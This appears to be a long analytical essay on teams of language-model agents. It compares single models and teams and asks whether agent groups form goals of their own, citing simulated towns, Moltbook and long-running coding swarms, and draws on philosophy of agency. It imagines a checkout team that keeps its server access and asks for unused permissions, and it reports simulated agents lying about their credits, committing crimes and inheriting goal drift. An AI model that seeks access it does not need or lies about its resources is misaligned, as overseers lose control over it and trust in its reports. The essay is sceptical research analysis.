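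How can discussion make a group worse? In a simple model of debate, a wrong member becomes right with probability $a$ in each round, and a right member becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the members are right, that share changes on average by

$$(1-p)a - pb,$$

which is negative when $p$ is greater than $a/(a+b)$. Say that 30 per cent of wrong members are persuaded of the truth and 10 per cent of right members are talked out of it. The threshold is then 75 per cent. A group in which 80 per cent start out right will get worse, even though any given wrong member is three times as likely to change its mind as a right one. The model ignores the fact that a large majority is more persuasive than a small one.

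Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern in an audit of nine studies. Teams beat a single quick answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of these they lost their advantage when he compared them with several independent answers. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than alternatives that used several independent answers or matched the team on some other resource, and they did no better than these alternatives in 74 per cent of cases. These figures probably exaggerate how badly teams do in general, because six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits.

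Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, controlled the budget directly. They gave four models questions that require several facts in sequence, and capped the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) available for reasoning. A single model could use the whole allowance, while teams had to divide it. They tried five kinds of team. In the sequential design, which most resembles a lone model's reasoning, each member does one step and passes on its result. These are the average shares of correct answers:

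| Reasoning tokens | Single model | Sequential team | Debate | Best of the five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

Teams beat single models only with a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for either to reason usefully. With large budgets, the best teams nearly matched the single models. Token use wasn't exactly equal, because the budget limited how much a model could reason but didn't require it to use every token. But the single models generally used fewer tokens than the teams, so this difference doesn't explain the single models' strong results.

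Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $C$ be everything a single model can read and $M$ the messages that team members write on the basis of it. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

since a summary of a file can't contain more information about the answer $Y$ than the file does. Every handover in a team risks leaving something out. The inequality concerns what is available to an ideal reader, though, and real models often overlook things in front of them.

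### Where a group might have the advantage

When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the material's tokens with random ones, the sequential team beat the single model. Breaking the problem into steps seems to have helped the team separate the useful parts from the noise. On clean material, the team and the single model made different mistakes. On one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the team got 72 questions right that the single model got wrong, and the single model got 124 right that the team got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes helped it find the answer and sometimes misled it.

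A group should have a larger advantage when its members know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that had to choose among four candidates. Each copy saw some shared facts, which favoured the wrong candidate, and part of the remaining facts, which together favoured the right one. The copies chose the right candidate 18.2 per cent of the time when they debated, and 1.0 per cent of the time when they voted without communicating, using almost the same amount of computation.

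This is weak evidence for communication, because guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Copies that received irrelevant messages from other problems scored 24.8 per cent, which was better than the debaters. A single copy that saw all the facts scored 92.5 per cent. The group had all the information it needed, but its members mentioned all their private facts in only 6 per cent of the problems, and they almost never dissented when their colleagues agreed on the wrong candidate.

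That evidence comes from one small model, far behind those of late 2026, and stronger models may share information much better. Outside checks might also help, since a debate can keep good changes and reject bad ones if a reliable test judges every proposed revision. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi added such a test to a programming task, real discussion led to scores 8.7 points higher than irrelevant messages did, but with only 80 problems the difference could have been chance. Mixing two different models made their errors less alike but did not improve their joint vote.

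Kim and colleagues ran the closest comparison to the checkout team's work, testing agents on repairing software and using a computer's command line. In the 18 comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi took from their study, single agents and teams with a coordinator had the same limit on the number of steps. The teams scored higher in five comparisons but 4.2 points lower on average. These tasks are much smaller than writing a compiler, which may involve more material than any one model can read at once. In that case, the inequality about summaries gives little reason to prefer a single model.

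The owner could measure what collaboration adds in the checkout team by giving one model the same total budget, tools and test server, and letting it keep notes between steps. That model would write the retry, make the trial purchases and correct the double charge itself. If it did as well as the team, the repair would be a poor example of an ability that only a group has.

That result would not refute the single-agent claim, since a team can pursue a goal as a unit without outperforming one model.

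## Whether groups of models form goals of their own

A team of models that pursues a goal as a unit may only be pursuing its owner's goal. A group has a goal of its own only if it aims at something nobody gave it. In 2026, researchers and journalists could look for such goals in several new settings, including simulated towns, a social network for AI agents, and teams of models that wrote software for weeks. People easily see purpose in a crowd, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as a group's own goal.

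### Four conditions

Suppose the checkout team starts to act as if it were trying to keep its access to the shop's servers. It logs in every night for no reason connected with payments, and it asks the owner to extend permissions that it no longer uses. Keeping access would be a good candidate for the group's own goal if it met four conditions:

1. *No prompt contains it.* The owner's instruction doesn't ask for it or plainly imply it, and neither do the roles, rules and files that people wrote for the team.
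2. *Members run alone do not pursue it.* A single model with the same tools and the whole job doesn't guard its access.
3. *The group returns to it after a disturbance.* If the owner cancels the permissions, the team looks for another way to get them back, even when the checkout needs no work.
4. *It survives the replacement of a member.* If the owner swaps the planner for a different model, the team still guards its access, and the newcomer joins in.

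The first condition excludes assigned goals. Messages between members don't count as prompts here, because a goal that first appears in those messages is the kind we are looking for. The second condition is needed because training can also give a model goals. If every copy of a model guards its access when working alone, three copies that do so together are three agents with the same habit rather than a group with its own goal.

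The third condition separates a goal from a side effect. It requires the group to find another way to reach the same outcome when the first way is blocked. Withstanding small disturbances isn't enough, because a convention among models can do that without anyone aiming at it. The fourth condition excludes a group in which one inflexible member gets the others to follow it.

All this concerns functional agency, and a group could pass the test without having beliefs or anything at stake. Its goal can also have outside causes, as every human goal does. The test is strict, because a group that fails the second condition might still have a goal of its own. For example, a chess club may have the goal of promoting chess even though its members would all play chess anyway. But the evidence for such a goal would be weak, because the members' own goals would explain the same behaviour.

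### Five copies of one town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which language models ran virtual societies for fifteen days. The company Emergence AI built five copies of a town and put ten agents in each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran all the agents in one town, and the fifth town had a mixture of all four models. Several of these models were cheaper versions, not their makers' strongest.

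The residents could visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools. They kept diaries and long-term memories, and they received real news and weather. Their energy ran down constantly, and recharging it cost credits, which they earned by persuading one another that they had achieved something. A resident whose energy reached zero died. At the town hall they could propose new laws, new tools, or the creation or removal of a resident, and a proposal passed if 70 per cent voted for it. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the software included a tool for each.

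The towns began with the same roles, rules and resources, and ended very differently:

| Town | Survivors (of 10) | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 15 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

*Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) reports the crime counts for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini towns, and the count for the mixed town comes from a separate tally by Akkil and colleagues. In the Grok town, two residents were punching each other within hours, and everyone was dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini residents broke almost no rules, but they never voted, and they failed to keep themselves alive. The Gemini residents survived but committed crimes throughout, and they told one another elaborate stories that didn't match the state of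 their world.

These results come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues report that other runs ended in broadly the same way, although the numbers varied.

### What the instructions already contained

The models in the towns were given goals in their prompts, although the towns look like places where they were free to want anything. Every resident's prompt gave it the ultimate goal to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", and told it that it would die without energy. Each resident also had a profession with a "north star" to work toward, much as Park and colleagues gave Isabella the goal of throwing a party.

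Many of the striking events follow from these prompts. On the first day in the Claude town, a resident named Flora proposed a tax on inaction. Her role was to push for taxes and penalties, and her north star was an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. Another resident proposed that all public research claims must be testable, and the town's constitution already required verifiable evidence for a discovery to be recognised. In the mixed town, Lovely, whose role was to preserve the town's shared history and create rituals, built a monument to dead residents out of coloured bricks.

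The prompts also encouraged some of the violence. They described violence as criminal, but the same passage listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, which every resident needed. The "conflict mediator" was supposed to stir up conflict, if necessary through physical confrontation. The arson tool's description reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Yetman correctly concludes that most of the models were violent even though the researchers told them not to be, but this conclusion leaves out the encouragement in the prompts.

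So the laws, the monument and some of the fighting fail the first condition. The difference between the towns meets it, because all five had the same prompts, but the obvious explanation for that difference is the models' training. Ten agents that each avoid crime will make a peaceful town, whether or not the town aims at peace. To test this explanation, Akkil and colleagues would have needed to put one agent of each kind in the town by itself, or among scripted neighbours, and they report no such control.

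In the Claude town, 98 per cent of the residents' 332 votes were in favour, even though the prompt told them to weigh each proposal critically and not to vote for everything. It is more likely that each resident is agreeable than that the group aims at consensus. A researcher could check by adding a resident who always votes no. If the others merely outvoted it, they would be showing the same habit as before. A shared aim would be more plausible if they rewrote proposals to win it over or changed the voting rules to exclude it.

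The peaceful town was not especially united either. Its residents passed nearly every law together, but they competed for resources as individuals. An audit of the town's accounts found 18 messages, more than in any other town, in which a Claude resident begged for credits and said it had none when it still had some.

### Influence between residents

The mixed town gives better evidence that interaction matters. A Claude resident called Kade committed no crimes in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora, now run by Gemini, burned down Kade's home twice. Kade then threatened her once and stole from her twice. Grok's rate of violations fell from 4.6 per cent of actions among other Grok agents to 0.4 per cent in the mixed town.

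Akkil and colleagues call this *normative drift*, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. They conclude that developers should test whole populations of agents as well as single models. Grok's results in the two towns are hard to compare directly, because they come from three residents in the mixed town and ten in the Grok town. Gemini also ran Flora and the conflict mediator in the mixed town, so Grok no longer had some of the roles most likely to lead to trouble.

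Even if the whole effect is real, it concerns members influencing one another. Kade stole in response to another resident's arson. Two of the ten residents committed 91 per cent of the mixed town's violations, so it would be misleading to say the town had turned to crime.

The closest thing to a group goal was an attempt to bring in a new resident. Early proposals to recruit one failed. After several deaths, the residents of the mixed town passed a proposal to create an agent called Lux, then spent days preparing a welcome protocol, restoring the town's archives and writing Lux a letter. The software recorded the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared. The attempt resembled a group goal because several residents worked on it, they returned to the idea after the early proposals failed, and no role description included recruiting new residents.

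Still, their instructions told them to survive and to do what was best for the community, and more residents would help with both. According to the letter, a fourth member would make the group more resilient to failures. So recruitment was probably a way to pursue goals they had been given. Nobody knows whether the group would have kept the plan if a member had been replaced, because no new resident joined any of the five towns.

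Researchers could test this properly on the same platform. Halfway through a run, they could replace the model behind one resident, quietly repeal a law the residents had invented, and block any attempt to pass it again. If the residents noticed the repeal and restored the law's effect by some other means, that would be much stronger evidence that the town had a goal than if they had merely kept the law on the books.

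### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents there soon appeared to debate their own consciousness, start a religion about crustaceans and declare humanity obsolete. Many people took this as a sign that the agents had developed goals of their own.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that people had prompted from posts that agents made by themselves. Most agents used software with a "heartbeat", which wakes the agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may step in at any time. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation,

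$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the intervals between posts}}{\text{mean interval}}.$$

An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV of about 0.18. One that posts after gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean gap but a CoV of about 1.3. Li counted an agent as autonomous if its CoV was below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it was above 1.

Li classified 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six viral episodes to the first accounts that posted about them and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one was prompted by the site's design, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

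Timing is an imperfect guide to whether a person directed a post. An agent might post irregularly because it found some discussions more relevant than others, and a person could have an agent advertise something exactly every four hours. Li found that promotional language and similar features of the posts had almost no relation to their timing. Li finds independent support in a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular agents made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that their owners were attentive, but attentive owners don't necessarily write the posts.

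*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimated from posting patterns and profile disclosures that only 15 to 20 per cent of active posters were under some human steering. That study first removed automated spam, which made up 58 per cent of its posts, so its estimate and the previous one describe different populations. They also use different criteria. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days, argues that nobody can determine from the site's data whether a given agent is autonomous, because the site doesn't verify this.

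The disagreement matters less than it seems for the claim that groups of models form their own goals, because even an agent that nobody touches after setup works from files that a person wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how these files specify an agent's beliefs, personality, topics and rules for posting, and compares the result to a "programmable persona". The heartbeat can show that nobody manually triggered a post about religion, but not that nobody had asked the agent to be interested in religion. One agent interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) described itself as its user's agent and "not an independent voice", though such self-descriptions are weak evidence either way.

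Moltbook also seems to have been poor at sustaining a shared aim. In Li's data, 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents rarely returned one another's comments. Li estimates that the characteristics of a thread's content faded by half over 0.72 levels of reply in threads that autonomous agents started and 0.58 levels in threads that people started, which would leave about 38 and 30 per cent after one level. A group whose conversations fade this fast needs another way to keep its members working towards the same goal, such as the memory files in which agents could have carried a goal from thread to thread.

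The shutdown is a poor test of whether the agents would resume a common project after a disturbance, because they couldn't come back until their owners logged them in. Three quarters of the agents that Li had first classed as autonomous never reappeared in the longer period of observation, perhaps only because their owners had lost interest.

### Teams that work for weeks

Large teams of coding agents stay on course much better than Moltbook does. The sixteen agents that wrote a compiler for Anthropic used nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 for each place on the team, and $20,000 of computing to produce 100,000 lines of code. The project continued across all these sessions and despite the faults that tests revealed, so it comes close to meeting the third and fourth conditions.

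But it fails the first, because Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, told the agents to write a compiler that could build the Linux kernel. According to *Claude built a C compiler* (Ríos, 2026), people wrote none of the core code and only designed the agents' environment. That environment included tests and reference outputs, which gave people a good deal of control over the goal because failed tests corrected agents that strayed.

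*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) reports that hundreds of agents at Cursor worked on one project for weeks and wrote over a million lines of code. The project was a web browser, which Fortune (2026) called buggy and incomplete. Here the models set more of the goals. According to Willison's (2026) note on the report, planners and sub-planners created the tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge, also a model, decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The engineers had chosen the project and assigned the role of judge.

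Cursor had first let the agents coordinate themselves through a shared file. According to Plushcap's summary of *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, this caused bottlenecks and made the agents averse to risk, so the engineers introduced fixed roles. The group had become cautious without anyone asking it to. If avoiding risk had been the group's goal, it would have found ways to stay cautious in the new roles. But the fixed roles seem to have solved the problem, so the caution was probably a side effect of the old arrangement.

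In July 2026, about 1,200 agents formed a group that nobody had planned, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI had set them to work separately on a very hard security test, but they found one another through a message board, organised themselves into a hierarchy, and kept their joint project going after its first leader handed over to a successor. This is the strongest case so far for the single-agent claim outside a laboratory. It also meets the fourth condition at least once, since the project outlasted the agent that started it.

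It is less clear whether the group had a goal of its own. Every member already had the task of beating the test, and the organisation was a means to that. Baronchelli (2026), in *AI: the swarm is here*, describes the incident as coordination and denies that a new subject appeared. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that a group goal might still develop, because a model's sense of what it is can shift with the conversation. Agents that read a group's messages may come to identify with the group, and might then act for its sake. This is only a hypothesis, but an experimenter could check it by giving each agent an easy way to pass the test alone. If the agents still worked to keep the organisation together, they would have acquired an aim that their task doesn't explain.

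The size of such groups makes the first condition harder to check. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, points to a group of about 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on one problem, and thinks people can keep track of perhaps ten. Software can search the messages of 10,000 agents for the first appearance of an aim, but only if somebody knows what to search for.

### Measuring how hard a model pursues a goal

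None of these cases includes a deliberate test of whether the group would return to its goal. Researchers have run such tests on single models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model that tries its best can therefore be more goal-directed than a strong one that slacks off. Their measure is

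$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]$ is how well the model does on average, $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]$ is how well random choices would do, and the maximum is how well the model would do if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

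In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two toy blocks in a simulation. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so it had to measure repeatedly to be accurate. If random pairs give towers of 15 centimetres on average, the model measures well enough to reach 17.5, and its towers actually average 17, its score is $(17-15)/(17.5-15) = 0.8$. Everitt and colleagues estimated the achievable height by separately testing how accurately the model measured single blocks, then simulating what that accuracy would allow.

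Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but continued after only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait of a model.

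Another task closely resembles the third condition. Everitt and colleagues had each model build a tower of fifteen blocks, used software to knock it down partway through, and recorded whether the model rebuilt it. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main measure also tended to rebuild more.

Researchers could apply both methods to a team. They would test the planner, programmer and tester on separate parts of the job, calculate what the team could achieve if each member worked to its ability, and compare this with what the team achieved. They could also undo a day's work and see whether the team restored it.

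However, this wouldn't identify a goal of the team's own, because the formula requires a measure of success, $R$, which Everitt and colleagues always took from the prompt. They note that models may also have goals from training, such as keeping answers short, which their method doesn't measure. To look for an unassigned goal, researchers would have to guess the goal and write a measure of success for it before seeing the test runs.

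Good performance on an assigned goal doesn't rule out a different goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a capable system with different internal objectives may still do what people want because that is useful to it. For example, a team of models assigned to run an online shop's checkout would have good reason to keep it running if the team's own goal were to keep its access to the shop's servers.

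### Is drift a new goal?

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal, then either exposed them to competing goals or had them temporarily pursue another goal as a step toward the first. They measured how far the agents departed from a neutral baseline over records of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents they tested drifted to some degree, and more so under pressure or when a long task required them to adapt.

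Newer models are better at keeping to an assigned goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of an imaginary hedge fund, and recent models held to this goal well under pressure. But when the experimenters gave them a record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted the same way.

Suppose an agent at such a fund buys shares in wind farms for a month because a client asked for them, and keeps buying them after the client has left. It may have acquired a new goal, or it may only be repeating the purchases that fill its record. If the exchange stopped trading those shares, an agent that was only repeating itself would keep placing orders that fail, or go back to maximising profit, while an agent with a new goal would look for another way to invest in wind power.

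Drift seems more likely to come from repetition than from a new goal. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more prone to matching earlier patterns as their record grows. An agent that copies the last hundred entries in a log has lost its old goal without necessarily gaining another. On Everitt and colleagues' measure, its score for the assigned goal falls, but no other goal gets a high score. "Drift" would be the wrong word if another goal did score high and the agent overcame obstacles to reach it.

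Inherited drift creates a problem for the fourth condition. If the owner replaces the planner, the new planner will read the old one's notes and may pick up a deviation by imitating them. The deviation would then survive even if every member were replaced in turn, although no member ever aimed at it. Surviving replacement is therefore good evidence of a group goal only when the group also finds new ways to reach it. A useful test would be to add some members who haven't seen the old notes and check whether the others recruit them to pursue the goal.

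### Unruly swarms

A group can be unpredictable and dangerous without wanting anything. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on. Only the ten bring home a catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time.

They call a population of agents an *unruly swarm* if its interactions produce behaviour that we can't predict by aligning the agents one at a time. Aligning an agent means making it act according to human values. They argue that we should expect such swarms because a group of well-behaved agents won't necessarily behave well, and because any real environment will also contain agents that don't behave well.

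Suppose that over a few seasons more and more boats ignore the warnings, until all hundred do. Nobody planned this, and most of the captains would have preferred otherwise. Fishing among whales would still not be the fleet's purpose. If the harbour began to pay captains for turning back, most would, and the fleet would do nothing to stop them. A fleet with that purpose would resist, perhaps by sharing its profits with any captain tempted by the payments.

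Christian List makes the same distinction in an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms*, where he says that a crowd flowing through a public space may have emergent properties without being a group agent.

A group can also have a goal and be predictable. The team that wrote the compiler had an obvious goal, and anyone who knew it could predict much of what the team would do. "Emergent behaviour" in a report about AI agents may mean that the result surprised people, that the group was pursuing a goal, or both. Only the second meaning bears on whether the group is an agent.

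Whether a harmful group has a goal of its own affects what people should do about it. Bariach and Law want to shape the conditions and incentives under which agents interact, as a harbour might with fines. That should work on a swarm with no goal of its own, because its members respond to incentives individually. A group with its own goal would treat a fine as an obstacle, and its members might split the fine among themselves and continue. People would then have to change the goal or break up the group.

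## How such agency would differ from human agency

A team of models with a goal of its own could still be a very unfamiliar agent. Someone could copy the team, replace one of its members and delete its record of the past week, and it might keep pursuing the same goal. Nobody can do this to a person. Several philosophers therefore think it is more useful to ask what kind of agency a system has, and how much, than to ask whether it is an agent.

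### Agency as a profile

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's agency by its position on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness:* it seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and restores them after a disturbance. Bacteria and chess programs do this, but pocket calculators don't. At a high level, it also represents how good various outcomes are and which actions lead to them.
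- *Autonomy:* it can start acting without someone setting it going. It has more autonomy if its behaviour comes from learning rather than design, and if it can develop goals its designer never gave it.
- *Efficacy:* its behaviour affects the world without someone else in between.
- *Planning:* it can pursue an outcome for the sake of what that outcome makes possible later. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
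- *Intentionality:* it acts for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough for this that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

Psychologists can test for the higher level of goal-directedness in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant. If the rat stops pressing, it was acting for the food, and if it keeps pressing, it was following a habit.

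One system has more agency than another, taken as a whole, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of systems $A$ and $B$ on dimension $i$, then

$$A \succ B \iff a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i \text{ and } a_i > b_i \text{ for some } i.$$

Many pairs of agents can't be ranked by overall agency. A cat starts its own activity and moves through the physical world, while a coding agent can plan several days of work, so neither has more agency overall. A low score also doesn't mean that someone has less worth. Dung points out that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on every other dimension.

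Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated 2026) describes agency in terms of seven capacities instead: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. These work together. For example, a system that acts expecting one result and gets another can correct its picture of the world, so every action also tests that picture. A sponge larva that swims toward light has these capacities only to a low degree, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand in a current has none of them, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

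Agency may also vary with the setting. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, give the example of a self-driving car that copes well on a motorway but doesn't know how drivers in Lisbon make room for an ambulance. They argue that chatbots are social agents because they influence friendships, purchases and politics, although they are very unlike adult humans and hold no real place in a social hierarchy. To support this, they apply the three conditions of Barandiaran and his colleagues to conversation. A chatbot is a distinguishable partner in a conversation and shapes it according to rules. But its developers wrote many of those rules, and Barandiaran requires an agent's norms to come from its own activity, so Symons and Abumusab have shown that chatbots meet a looser version of his conditions.

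### The case for a threshold

Some philosophers think that placing systems on a scale of agency skips the main question, which is whether they act at all. If agency is the difference between doing something and having it happen, even complicated behaviour might be something that only happens. A river blocked by a landslide can flow around it and still reach the sea, but it isn't doing anything, even to a small degree. In 2009 the philosopher Kenneth Himma argued that only a being with intentional mental states can act, and that the capacity for agency seems to presuppose consciousness.

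Wong (2025) complains that writers on artificial agents give ethical and practical reasons for treating them as agents but simply assume that artificial agency is possible. Dung openly makes this assumption because an account that excluded machines could not be used to compare them. That is a good reason to want an account that includes machines, but it is not evidence that machines act.

Symons and Abumusab reply that definitions modelled on adult humans exclude too much. For example, a toddler who grabs a toy acts intentionally without much grasp of the consequences. They also say that when a car on autopilot crashes, we can't divide the blame without knowing which decisions the software made. Investigators do need to know this, but they could separate what the software did from what the driver did without calling the software an agent.

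Dung and Himma both set a threshold for agency and differ over how high it should be. Dung thinks that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent, whatever else it can do. The river fails this test because gravity explains its course and a goal would add nothing to the explanation. A profile is useful to both of them because it describes what a system can do, whether or not it meets the threshold.

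Timaite and Castelle regard agency as something people ascribe to one another, so they would say that a profile measures something other than agency. The profile would still be worth knowing, because whether a team can plan a month ahead doesn't depend on how anyone treats it.

### Four profiles compared

The table gives rough grades on Dung's dimensions and on learning, which comes from Chai and Railton's list. The single enhanced model does the same job as the checkout team.

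| | Adult human | Well-run firm | One enhanced model | Checkout team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | high | high | high within a task | high within a task |
| Autonomy | high | high | low | low to medium |
| Efficacy | high | high | medium | medium |
| Planning | decades | longer than a career | days | weeks |
| Acting for reasons | yes | partly | disputed | disputed |
| Learning | constant | through staff and records | through notes | through notes and routines |

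*Goal-directedness.* People and firms can drop a goal when it is no longer worth pursuing, as when a person stops cooking because the guests have cancelled or a firm closes an unprofitable product line. If the owner announced that the shop would stop taking cards next week, a current model would probably drop its work on card payments, and so would the team once the planner had changed the task list. But the model and the team would be responding to the goal's value within the job they were given, while a person can also weigh the job against the rest of her life.

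*Autonomy.* People start doing things because they get hungry or bored. A firm also starts its own activities, since the staff who start them are part of it, and its board can take it into a new line of business. The single model waits for a person or a timer to start it. It learned most of what it knows, which counts toward autonomy, but there is no clear case of such a model developing a lasting new goal. The team is slightly more autonomous than the single model because its members keep prompting one another after the owner has left.

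*Efficacy.* A human can act on the physical world directly, and a firm can do so through its employees. The model and the team act through software, but their actions can still affect people outside it, as when a customer is charged twice. If the owner has to approve every change to the live site, the model and the team have low efficacy.

A person can plan decades ahead, as when saving for a retirement forty years away, and a firm can keep to a plan after everyone who made it has left. A good model with notes can organise several days of work. The table's estimate of weeks for a team comes from large projects such as Cursor's browser, so a small team might not be able to plan that far ahead.

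Humans act for reasons, based on beliefs they can question. A firm's board can look up why it made a decision and reverse it, though people do the reflecting. Models store information, combine it and revise it in response to evidence, which covers much of what Dung requires for belief. Whether they can reflect on their reasons is less certain, because their results on tests of metacognition are uneven. In a team of models, the tester can criticise the programmer's reasons in writing. This is a kind of reflection, but it will not persuade someone who denies that any of the models has beliefs.

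People learn continuously because experience keeps changing their brains. A firm learns when its people do, and keeps some of the lessons in manuals. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so it learns by writing notes to itself. A team of models can also learn by changing its routines, for example by testing every payment twice.

By Dung's rule, the human has more agency than the single model or the team, unless the model has reasons and some ability the human lacks. But the human and the firm get almost the same grades despite being very different, because the dimensions measure only what an agent can do. When we use them, we assume we already know which thing is the agent, how long it lasts and what matters to it. Chai and Railton note that a company can pursue goals and answer for its conduct without a unified psyche. The biggest differences between people and teams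 of models are in these matters, which the profile leaves out.

### Which thing is the individual?

A human agent comes with a body, so we rarely have to ask how many there are. With language models, the question has several answers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare these candidates:

- *The model*, meaning the function that the architecture and weights define. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones.
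- *The physical instance*, meaning the hardware that runs the model. But one conversation can move from a server in New York to another in Texas, and one chip can serve many conversations at once.
- *The virtual instance*, meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware.
- *The thread*, meaning the whole conversation, even if a different model takes over halfway. David Chalmers prefers this answer.
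- *The persona*, meaning a stable character that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant.

Although a model can play anyone, its personas have a fairly simple internal basis, which is a reason not to dismiss them as too flimsy to count. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers had three models answer questions as 275 characters, from librarians to ghosts, and recorded the models' internal activity. In one model, four directions of variation accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between characters. In all three, the main direction ran from assistant-like roles to fantastical ones. A persona can also end in the middle of a conversation, when a user tricks the model into another character, and reappear in a million other conversations. Beckmann and Butlin think virtual instances and two kinds of persona are the best candidates, but don't choose among them.

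*This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six ways to frame an AI's self, including as a collective and as a model together with its surrounding software. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes an identity from the number of times it is realised, so a thousand copies could be one self realised a thousand times. If a team's planner, programmer and tester are copies of one model, we can therefore count one model, three virtual instances, perhaps one persona, and one team.

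One legal approach is to count agents by their goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can continue, and the law can deter them only by treating them as one agent.

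The devoted twins seem like one agent because they share all their goals and act on each other's behalf. Copies of the tester could be like them. Deleting one copy as a punishment would achieve nothing if the others carried on with the same work. But shared goals alone don't make a single agent. Two strangers who both want to save the whales are still two agents, and even agents with identical goals can fail to coordinate, as in the example of the payment library.

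Copying also turns a philosophical puzzle about identity into a routine event. Derek Parfit asked in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) what would happen to someone if surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body. Both survivors would remember his life, and neither would have a better claim to be him. The owner can copy the tester with one command, leaving two testers that both have a record of finding the double charge. She can later merge their notes and delete one. The team's boundaries might be easier to identify than its members', since the team has a shared folder and a set of permissions, much as a firm has accounts and an entry in a register.

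### Memory and continuity

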